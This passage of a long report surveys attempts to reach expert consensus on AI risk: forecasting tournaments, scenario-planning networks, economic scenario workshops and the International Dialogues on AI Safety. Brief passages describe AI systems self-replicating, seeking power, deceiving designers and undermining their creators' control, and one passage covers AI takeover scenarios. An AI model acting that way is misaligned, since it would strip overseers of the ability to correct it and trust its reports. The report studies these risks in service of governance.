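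The rankings are rough because there were only 22 participants, most forecasts took ten minutes or less, and only a few of the top places held up once FRI allowed for chance. FRI also asked about one event at a time, so nobody knows how far participants would move if several surprising things happened together. Even so, no single question could have moved the sceptics far in expectation. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would raise the average of their possible later estimates above 0.1%.

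### Disagreement about the longer run

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates of catastrophe suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups also gave similar answers when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included other terrible outcomes, such as the loss of half the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause at least one of these at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%.

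The groups disagreed far more about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explained only a small part of the disagreement, since the concerned group still gave a 32% chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%.

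These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted help much in predicting the future.

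Readers of the online summary argued about what this last difference means. One suggested that it follows from the positions themselves, because a sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would come about. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the concerned side should worry about failing to persuade people selected for good forecasting. The second reader has a point, but its strength depends on whether good forecasters are also good at forecasting AI.

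### The forecasts against events

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035. Experts had given it an 8.6% chance of happening that early, and superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also did better than expected on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four results, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcome, and superforecasters 9.7%.

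This supports the experts' view of AI progress, although four related results are a small sample. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology, for instance, and the experts more so. Neither group's members did better than a simple forecast of no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur.

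FRI had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but participants who had done well on the 38 questions were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who had done badly. The superforecasters' record is therefore no special reason to trust their low estimate for AI, nor do the experts' better guesses about benchmarks support their 3%. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, which favours pooling opinions.

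### A panel that follows the same people

In FRI's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions about once a month for three years. The project involves no debate or persuasion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on 339 experts, including computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. It attributes about half of the variation in their forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. About half of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if the experts agreed on a best guess.

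In the second survey, held in August and September 2025, experts forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard problems in mathematics. They gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For 2040, the middle half of their forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%.

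Forecasters' opinions do change as AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in its survey in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted AI's importance by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the difference between the groups fell by more than half in nine months. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point.

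The superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than the experts on every question. Their median year for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. FRI also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. LEAP's experts are a broader group than the AI specialists of 2022, so the comparison doesn't prove that superforecasters now expect faster progress than AI specialists do.

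That question asks people to predict what the panel will say rather than to state their own beliefs. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI revised its first report after critics showed that it had misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind.

In the ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the experts and superforecasters agreed that AI would probably cause serious harm. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance of a disaster that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Participants attributed their disagreement partly to different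 expectations about the response to smaller accidents, which some thought would prompt governments to act before anything so large could occur. In 2023, the concerned and sceptical groups had also disagreed about how society would respond.

### Why the groups did not converge

Stubbornness probably played some part. The believers in AI risk who overestimated how many others shared their fears had presumably spent too much time among people like themselves. But limited agreement is normal when opponents work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who took part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these scholars could run an experiment together, but no experiment can test forecasts about the year 2100.

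Ignorance is a less convincing explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. This may be largely because people who are already worried choose to study the subject, rather than because studying it makes them worried. FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments for concern, yet their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points.

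Different starting assumptions explain more. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed the arguments of well-known optimists and pessimists on a popular podcast, found, like FRI, that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. In principle, evidence can settle such questions, but it may have to be extremely strong. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, a person at 0.1% would reach 20% only after seeing something about 250 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A sceptic who stays close to 0.1% after eight weeks of discussion and a concerned participant who stays close to 20% cannot both be right about the risk, but each could have considered the other's arguments and still be reasonable.

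The incentives were also weak. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting contests poorly suited to the subject. Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, which doesn't require them to reconsider their own views, and in 2023 FRI paid participants by the hour. Better incentives might have made people more careful, but could not have supplied the missing evidence. Most of the 2023 cruxes will resolve by 2030, and the best of them was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

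People can agree on some decisions even while their forecasts differ. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity is 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". When FRI asked participants in the tournament how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share. But when asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats, the experts still put AI first, while the superforecasters gave more to preventing nuclear war than to AI.

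## Convergence Analysis: a network of scenario researchers and the Threshold 2030 conference

FRI's superforecasters and experts failed to agree in 2022, and Convergence Analysis took this as a reason to try something besides forecasting. The think tank, which had nine staff and a budget of $950,000 in 2024, wanted researchers to agree on a set of possible futures and on strategies that would work in them. It published a research plan in spring 2024 and founded a network of scenario researchers that July. In October it held Threshold 2030, a two-day conference on how AI might affect the economy by 2030.

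### The plan

People in AI governance disagree about how large the existential risk from AI is, which threat models account for most of it and which strategies would reduce it. In *AI Clarity*, Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024) proposed studying scenarios to make progress despite this disagreement. They acknowledged that forecasting might improve, but thought that nobody should rely on it.

Convergence Analysis also explained how its research was supposed to make the world safer. It would work out what advanced AI could do to society, then use the findings to help people make better decisions, including by "building consensus within the AI safety community", informing the public and advising governments. It expected researchers, policymakers and the public to agree more about the main safety issues, policies to rest on likely and important scenarios, and funders to support the strategies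 that mattered most.

The research had six steps:

1. Collect the scenarios that other people have published, and identify the ways in which AI could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Pick the parameters on which the scenarios differ.
3. Combine those parameters to generate further scenarios, and judge how plausible each one is.
4. Collect the strategies that people have proposed for AI safety and governance.
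5. Test how each strategy performs across the scenarios.
6. Recommend the strategies that best reduce existential risk in all plausible scenarios.

Scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years would get the most attention, because they leave society the least time to prepare.

Picking parameters is hard because, as Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out, something one actor has to accept may be a decision for another. For example, a small company has to accept whether international safety standards exist, while for a large government this is a policy choice. A list of scenarios that suits one of them may not suit the other, which makes it harder for the whole field to share a list.

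Combining the parameters is harder still, because a handful of them can produce hundreds of scenarios. One alternative is to draw a diagram of how the parameters influence each other. Clarke and colleagues did this with 26 parameters, each with a smaller model of its own. Researchers can then represent a strategy as a change to one parameter and use the diagram to see how the change affects the probability of catastrophe. Convergence Analysis considered this method fragile because it works only if the diagram's connections are correct, and nobody has seen a transition to transformative AI before.

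By the end of 2024 the programme had produced ten articles and reports, according to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*. One described four futures that differ in whether AI systems pursue goals of their own and seek power by default. Another, written with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures, compared three strategies under different assumptions about when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align. The sixth step was meant to find a strategy that came out best in all plausible scenarios, but the review does not name one.

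The plan also gives little detail on how researchers would reach consensus. Convergence Analysis would publish blog posts, and readers would respond. It set no test for whether researchers agreed more afterwards. FRI had recorded everyone's estimates, so it could tell that its own attempt had failed.

Bullock and colleagues considered how their work might do harm. Detailed scenarios could reveal faster routes to advanced AI or help careless developers, and talk of powerful AI could attract investment and intensify competition. To limit these risks, they promised to review the effects of their work, describe dangers alongside benefits and withhold sensitive details. They did not list the risk that the field might agree too early, although agreement was one of their aims.

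Scenario planning offers some protection against that, because a group that considers nine futures isn't relying on a single one. But the group can still agree too early on which parameters define those futures. If everyone describes the future by when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align, the scenarios will leave out a danger that depends on who controls the supply of chips.

### Theories of victory

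Anyone who tests strategies needs a standard of success. In *AI governance needs a theory of victory*, Katzke and Bullock (2024) argue that AI governance has mostly defined success as avoiding a series of disasters, and that it is easier to work towards one good outcome. They compare this to chess, where a beginner often does better to learn one sound arrangement of pieces than to memorise every opening trap. They also worry that people fighting different threats may undermine one another without noticing.

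A theory of victory consists of an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. In the endgame, existential risk from AI must stay negligible for a very long time, and humanity must still be free to decide what it wants from AI. The strategy has to be plausible, so it can't depend on persuading every company to stop voluntarily and at once. It also has to tell people what to do, which rules out hoping that AI runs into an unforeseen technical barrier. Since nobody knows which scenario will come about, the full theory may include a different endgame and strategy for each one.

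Katzke and Bullock roughly define a "negligible" risk as one for which the expected time until a catastrophe is several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly risk is constant, it equals one divided by the expected time, so a thousand years corresponds to 0.1% a year. That adds up to about 9.5% over a century, which few people would call negligible.

One of the three candidates they discuss is an AI moratorium, under which countries would jointly prevent development beyond some threshold for as long as necessary. This would remove the danger at its source, and humanity could lift the ban later. But it would take unprecedented coordination, and governments and companies would have strong reasons to cheat. Katzke and Bullock recall that after 1945 some physicists wanted international control of nuclear weapons, and that Niels Bohr's attempt to arrange it between the United States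 and the Soviet Union failed.

An "AI leviathan" would be a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The first developer could set it up alone, much as Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm. A leviathan could solve the problem of enforcement, but if its builders made a mistake, the mistake might be impossible to correct. The proposal also leaves open who should build the leviathan and whose interests it would serve.

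Under defensive acceleration, governments and developers would develop protective technologies, such as better cybersecurity and defences against engineered diseases, faster than the means of attack. Governments can start now by funding research. But private companies have little reason to favour defence, and it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will mainly help attackers or defenders.

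Katzke and Bullock decline to choose between the three theories. They ask people in AI governance to state which they favour, publicly where appropriate. Until one is clearly better, they suggest backing measures that help several at once, such as raising public awareness and strengthening the organisations that work on governance. The later joint statement in Asterisk reaches common ground in the same way, by choosing measures that are useful whichever side is right.

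Stating the theories openly may also make disagreements more visible. One commenter on the post argued that a lasting moratorium would eventually have to cover laptops and phones, because better algorithms would let them run dangerous models. Another replied that this depends on how far algorithms can improve. The first commenter favoured a leviathan and wanted others to abandon defensive acceleration, because many steps towards it would hinder a leviathan. If that is right, two groups that both want to prevent a catastrophe may be working against each other, as Katzke and Bullock feared. They are better off knowing this, even though it does not produce consensus.

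Other organisations have taken up similar ideas. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, maps high-level views of how to get through the arrival of powerful AI. It considers takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a few hands. *Visions of Victory*, a unit of a BlueDot online course, lists both the report and Katzke and Bullock's post as optional reading.

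### The AI Scenarios Network and CFG

Convergence Analysis launched the AI Scenarios Network in July 2024, and the network soon had more than 30 expert members. Convergence Analysis called it the first network of AI scenario researchers from different organisations and wanted it to make the case for scenario research in AI governance. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank that took part, describes it more modestly as an informal study group in which researchers from civil society organisations met regularly, shared ideas and criticised each other's scenarios. Convergence Analysis's review of 2024 mentions no joint report or statement by the network, so its influence is visible mainly in what its members published separately.

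CFG's own scenarios are the best-documented example. Its staff worked on them from August 2024 to April 2025, starting with 25 parameters that could change an important decision about AI. They kept nine that were reasonably independent of each other. They dropped job losses, for instance, because those depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, which other parameters already covered. The nine included automated AI research, a method for aligning AI that people can no longer supervise, and a binding agreement among at least 20 countries.

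CFG treated each parameter as something that either happens or does not, which gives 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. The staff then ruled out pairs and triplets of outcomes that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They assumed, for example, that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI had begun to automate AI research. That rule alone eliminates 128 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with 20 outside experts.

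The results appear in CFG's *The future of AI* as five scenarios with two endings each:

- In Plateau, progress stalls and AI remains useful but narrow. Society either adapts comfortably or suffers a wave of cyberattacks that use freely available models.
- In Big AI, a few companies sell capable agents. The endings differ in whether digital workers drive growth or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
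- In Diplomacy, a major AI incident slows development, and the world moves towards either a licensing system or an unstable pause.
- In Arms Race, rivalry between the United States and China ends in war or in a long standoff.
- In Take-off, AI speeds up its own development, and in one ending people lose control of it.

CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. It added the standoff after expert reviewers suggested that governments might act more cautiously.

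CFG assigned no probabilities because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously, but its choice of futures still shapes what they will conclude. The staff left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do not lead to large-scale misuse. They said they did so because these futures were less relevant to policy, not because they were unlikely. An official who used the set to decide whether to restrict such models would therefore see the harm they could cause, but no future in which the restriction was unnecessary.

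The scenarios also drew on a small circle of people. CFG's reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Bullock and Zershaaneh Qureshi, two of the four writers of Convergence Analysis's plan. CFG used *AI 2027*'s estimates as an upper limit on the computing power available for training AI. The exchange probably improved the scenarios, but similarities between the two projects are not independent evidence that both are right.

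### Two days in Boston

Convergence Analysis and Metaculus hosted Threshold 2030 on 30 and 31 October 2024, and FLI covered the cost of about $77,000. According to *Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), 30 economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters took part, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the United Nations, the OECD, MIT and Stanford. Convergence Analysis's review puts the number at 25. The larger figure may include staff from Convergence Analysis, Metaculus and FLI, since all three appear in the list of organisations represented.

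One aim was to build "stronger connections & consensus" between AI policy experts and leading economists. The organisers did not ask participants to agree on how fast AI would advance. They presented three levels of capability for 2030 and told participants to set their own expectations aside while they considered them:

1. AI systems are more powerful versions of the language models of 2024. They mostly respond to human direction and do not take the initiative or act independently.
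2. AI outperforms people on 95% of well-defined tasks, but is worse at combining tasks, handling many responsibilities and communicating with people. It still needs oversight.
3. AI matches or surpasses people in all mental work and can take over nearly any human job.

On the first day, participants wrote separately about life in each of these worlds and produced more than 100 pages. For the weakest scenario they described modest unemployment and lower wages in creative industries. For the strongest they described unemployment of up to 40%, governments that pay everyone a basic income, and AI systems that largely write political programmes. Most expected the leading AI countries to pull ahead of the rest.

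On the second day, the participants split into five groups to draw causal diagrams. Each diagram traced the effects of measurable quantities, through intermediate steps, to an economic outcome. For example, the length of clinical trials in 2030 reflects how governments regulate drugs developed with AI, and that regulation affects productivity. The groups studied productivity, the spread of AI through the economy, income inequality, the economies of developing countries and quality of life. They also used the diagrams to predict some of the measurable quantities in the strongest scenario.

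Participants then debated whether workers' share of national income would rise or fall by 2030. One side argued that AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive, while the other argued that AI had begun to replace people in call centres and content production. Opinions converged on a roughly stable share, largely because it had stayed flat through earlier technological changes, including the internet. Economists and AI specialists thus agreed, but only about a period of about five years, and participants were much less certain about the period after 2030.

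They made less progress on policy. Cheng and colleagues found a "glaring lack" of research on concrete economic policies for AI, and described expert consensus on the role of government as a future opportunity.

### Unemployment of 40% and forecasts close to the trend

Participants also answered ten forecasting questions on Metaculus, this time using their own expectations about AI. They predicted 9% fewer programmers in 2030 than in 2024, 6% more physicians, a stable share of income for workers and growth in median income close to the existing trend. They expected global unemployment to rise by 2%. This could mean two percentage points or 2% more unemployed people, but both are far below 40%.

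The two results can both be right because the essays describe what would happen if AI could do all mental work by 2030, while the forecasts also account for how likely that is. Suppose a participant thinks unemployment will be 40% in the strongest scenario and 5% otherwise, and gives the strongest scenario a 5% chance. The participant's mean forecast should then be 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 5, or 6.75%. The median forecast would stay close to 5%, since the participant thinks the strongest scenario is unlikely.

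If the strongest scenario had a higher chance, such as 14%, the average would rise to 9.9%, about twice the present rate. So participants who gave average forecasts near the trend must either have thought that scenario very unlikely or not have believed their own 40% figure. Some may well have doubted the figure. One conclusion of the conference was that practical obstacles would limit the spread of AI until 2030 even if its abilities advanced rapidly. It is hard to see how AI could put 40% of workers out of a job by then if most employers had barely started to use it.

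The published summary gives no probabilities for the three scenarios, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference came from doubts about the technology and how much from doubts about its effects. Better evidence about AI progress would help with doubts about the technology, but a model's good test results will not persuade someone who doubts the effects because they think companies adopt new tools slowly.

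### Economists' forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid progress

A later study with the Forecasting Research Institute collected numerical forecasts, which were missing from the earlier work. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each participant gave an overall forecast for the American economy, a forecast assuming each of three levels of AI progress by 2030, and the probability of each level.

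In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people in most mental and physical tasks. The average economist gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters expected somewhat slower progress, giving the slow scenario 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%.

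The median economist forecast annual growth of 2.5% both up to 2030 and in the late 2040s. If AI progress is rapid, the forecasts were 3.3% and 3.5%. AI experts expected more, with 5.3% in the late 2040s after rapid progress. In that scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts attributed about half of such a decline, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. This measure differs from the unemployment rate, but the economists clearly expected far less disruption than the essays from Boston described, even with 20 more years for AI to spread.

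The survey also showed where the disagreement lies. Two economists might both expect 6% growth if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 80%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 5.2%, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Two others might both put that chance at 50% and expect 2% growth otherwise, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other 9%. Their forecasts, 2.5% and 5.5%, are about as far apart, but they disagree only about how much rapid progress would affect the economy.

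Karger and colleagues broke down the experts' disagreement about the long run in this way and found that most of it concerned the economic effects of highly capable AI rather than the pace of progress. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If the result is right, most of the economic dispute would remain even if experts agreed on how fast AI will advance, and scenarios that differ only in AI's abilities miss the more important uncertainty. Threshold's causal diagrams may therefore have been a better use of the participants' time than its three scenarios.

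The sample is a reason for some caution about the results. The team contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. After checks on their qualifications, 69 economists remained. They were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this. The survey took eight hours on average, so it probably attracted people with a particular interest in AI.

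The economists agreed more on policy than the participants in Boston had. About 72% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, while 37% supported a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. The public favoured both retraining and the broader measures.

### Estimating what a policy would change

Governments also need to know how much a measure would help. Metaculus and FLI had tried to estimate this in spring 2023 at AI Pathways, a two-day workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI and policy. According to Metaculus, the organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 that differed in how quickly AI advances, whether one or many developers lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate or compete.

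Specialists identified and ranked developments that would push the world towards each scenario. The organisers then took about 20 of the most important and looked for American policies or agreements between companies that could affect them. Mixed teams estimated the probability of various outcomes. For controls on AI hardware, for instance, they estimated how likely it was that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030, defined as using at least a tenth of the computing power that had produced the first transformative AI. The workshop compared two median estimates, 51% and 68%.

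A difference of 17 percentage points would matter to a government. But only five or six people answered each question on average, so one or two of them could have moved the median considerably. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative. The workshop is more useful for showing that a group can compare the world with and without a policy than for judging any particular policy.

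One team also wrote a story in which the world agrees to pause AI development. OpenAI releases GPT-5 in mid-2025, about when it actually did. In 2026, terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians, and the scandal leads to a treaty. The pause depends partly on China being at least five years behind throughout the story, which leaves only a few developers to restrain. In reality, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model in January 2025.

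### The British scenarios and an outdated lower limit

The most official of these exercises comes from the Government Office for Science, which advises the British government. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office developed in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. For the first set, officials chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones until 13 remained, and the experts voted for the five that they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 version separates job losses from the adoption of AI, which makes six uncertainties, and again has five scenarios:

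| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Limited adoption; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | Wider adoption and considerable job losses; many harms are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
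| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Widespread job losses; profits go mostly abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks | High growth, job losses and severe risks from misaligned AI |

GO-Science wants departments to use the set as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". Officials agree to test their policies against the same five scenarios, but they do not have to agree on which is likely, and the document gives no probabilities. This makes plans easier to compare, but if the list omits a future, every department will overlook it.

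Such lists also become outdated quickly. GO-Science developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later. The Threshold scenario with the least capable AI became outdated even faster. It assumed that AI in 2030 would mostly wait for people's instructions, but GO-Science wrote in June 2026 that AI systems already operated with a high degree of autonomy. It cited METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that the best models complete on their own about half the time. That length had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

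AI therefore passed Threshold's lower limit for its abilities in 2030 in less than two years. CFG's Plateau has a similar problem, since it describes investment drying up and progress levelling off by late 2026. The economic half of the weakest scenario may prove more accurate. Unemployment could still be modest with autonomous agents if companies are slow to reorganise work around them, and most of the economists in the 2026 survey expected something like this.

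### Influence and what became of the programme

Convergence Analysis says in its 2024 review that its advice directly informed a proposed US reporting rule for developers of advanced AI, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI included specific wording from its recommendations. It credits both to a report on national registries of AI models.

The dates make the American claim doubtful, at least for the report. The US Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposed rule in September 2024, and Convergence Analysis published the report in October. The think tank may have advised the bureau earlier, but the report could only have contributed to comments on the existing proposal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that the rule was meant to carry out.

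The European claim is more plausible but hard to confirm. The review appeared in March 2025, when the code was still a draft, and does not quote the relevant wording. The final version, published that July, commits developers to reporting on their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, an arrangement that resembles a registry. But about a thousand participants contributed to the code, and many wanted more reporting. The review gives a franker account of a proposal for a register of AI chips, which reached a committee of the US House of Representatives and went no further.

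Outside evidence is stronger for the programme's effect on other researchers. CFG confirms that the network met and that people from Convergence Analysis commented on its scenarios, and BlueDot includes the post on theories of victory in its course. This evidence fits the original plan, which began with the AI safety community, but it does not show that any members of that community came to agree with each other.

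It is unclear whether the network and its host are still active in 2026. Convergence Analysis warned in March 2025 that its money would run out in June and that it needed another $440,000 to continue until the end of the year. It depended heavily on FLI, which had supplied $357,000 of the $800,000 it raised in 2024. Bullock had by then moved to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. Cheng, who hosted Threshold 2030, is now director of research at the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that wants everyone to share in the economic benefits of advanced AI. He also leads the AGI Social Contract, a group of experts writing the concrete economic proposals that the conference found missing.

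## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the workshop on autonomous AI development

Since October 2023, senior AI scientists from China and Western countries have held four closed meetings and published a joint statement after each. While Convergence Analysis and CFG had asked researchers to agree on a list of possible futures, these scientists tried to agree on things that AI must never do. In 2023 they asked for "clear red lines" but named none. In 2024 they named five, including a ban on AI improving itself without human approval. They did not define approval, so a later workshop tried to turn that red line into measures that AI companies could carry out.

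### How the meetings work

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Russell helped draft the 2015 research agenda, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, started as a project of FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

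Fynn Heide, who co-founded the Safe AI Forum, had also co-written a guide to such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023). He and his co-authors based their advice largely on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control from 1957, and on track II diplomacy, in which people from rival countries meet without representing their governments. They recommended the Chatham House Rule because people speak more freely under it, and because a good proposal can fail once outsiders know who made it. They also suggested that organisers consider keeping some names secret. In the 1960s, President Johnson's administration had avoided Pugwash for fear of being accused of dealing with communist stooges.

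The guide also explains why the meetings are small and selective. It advises organisers to pick people who want to solve the problem and have useful connections, and to send a deadlocked question to a smaller working group. It advises participants to treat the meeting as a joint inquiry rather than a negotiation. Technical questions help with this because they often have clearer right answers than political ones. Guest and colleagues admit that confidentiality reduces accountability. They also warn that talk of dangerous AI can backfire, since they have repeatedly seen people respond by becoming keener to build powerful systems.

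Public accounts give only an outline of the drafting. In Beijing, participants discussed research and regulation on the first day, agreed on a text, and presented it to Chinese officials and company heads on the second. They publish each statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions of the first statement differ slightly. In English, the signers believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while in Chinese they believe that it will. In the English version, developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems will not cross red lines. The Chinese version requires them to prove this to get the regulators' approval, which is closer to a licence. These differences may be accidents of translation, but they matter because the statement is the main thing such a meeting produces.

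### Four statements

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and the organisers released its statement on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists 19 signatories. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level and require independent audits, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They also recommended setting red lines and immediately shutting down any AI system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They gave no examples of red lines, so each signatory could have had different ones in mind.

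The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, supplied one. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signers proposed that no AI system should:

- have the ability to make copies of itself, or to make itself better, "without explicit human approval and assistance";
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
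- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because a test for dangerous abilities is unreliable if the system can hide them. The signers wanted developers to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, through thorough experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof. Under their proposal, a country would keep its access to world markets only if an international audit found its rules strict enough. The signers no longer asked for automatic shutdown and focused on prevention.

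In September 2024 the group met in Venice and worked on what should happen before an AI system reaches a red line. Gardels reproduces the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Early-warning thresholds would mark the level of ability at which a model might be getting close to a red line. Models below that level would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. An international body would bring national AI safety authorities together. In a New York Times report that appears in Portside's *Sunday Science*, Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed all four statements, explained the need for a plan by asking "who are you going to call?" if someone detected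 models that were starting to improve themselves.

The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt mainly with deception. The signers asked for safety checks before and after release, for red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and for research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI noted a change of tone in its *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the conference that followed. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, but this time the signers warned that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but no public statement from it is known.

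The signers are a fairly stable group. Six people, including Bengio, Yao and Russell, signed all four statements. People from several Chinese companies have signed, including the head of the developer Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research in Beijing. From the leading American developers, Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, but IDAIS lists nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind under any of the four.

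### The red line on self-improvement

This red line covers both exact copies of an AI system and new systems of similar or greater ability. It is meant to keep people in control of automated AI research, which most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed ranked among the most severe risks.

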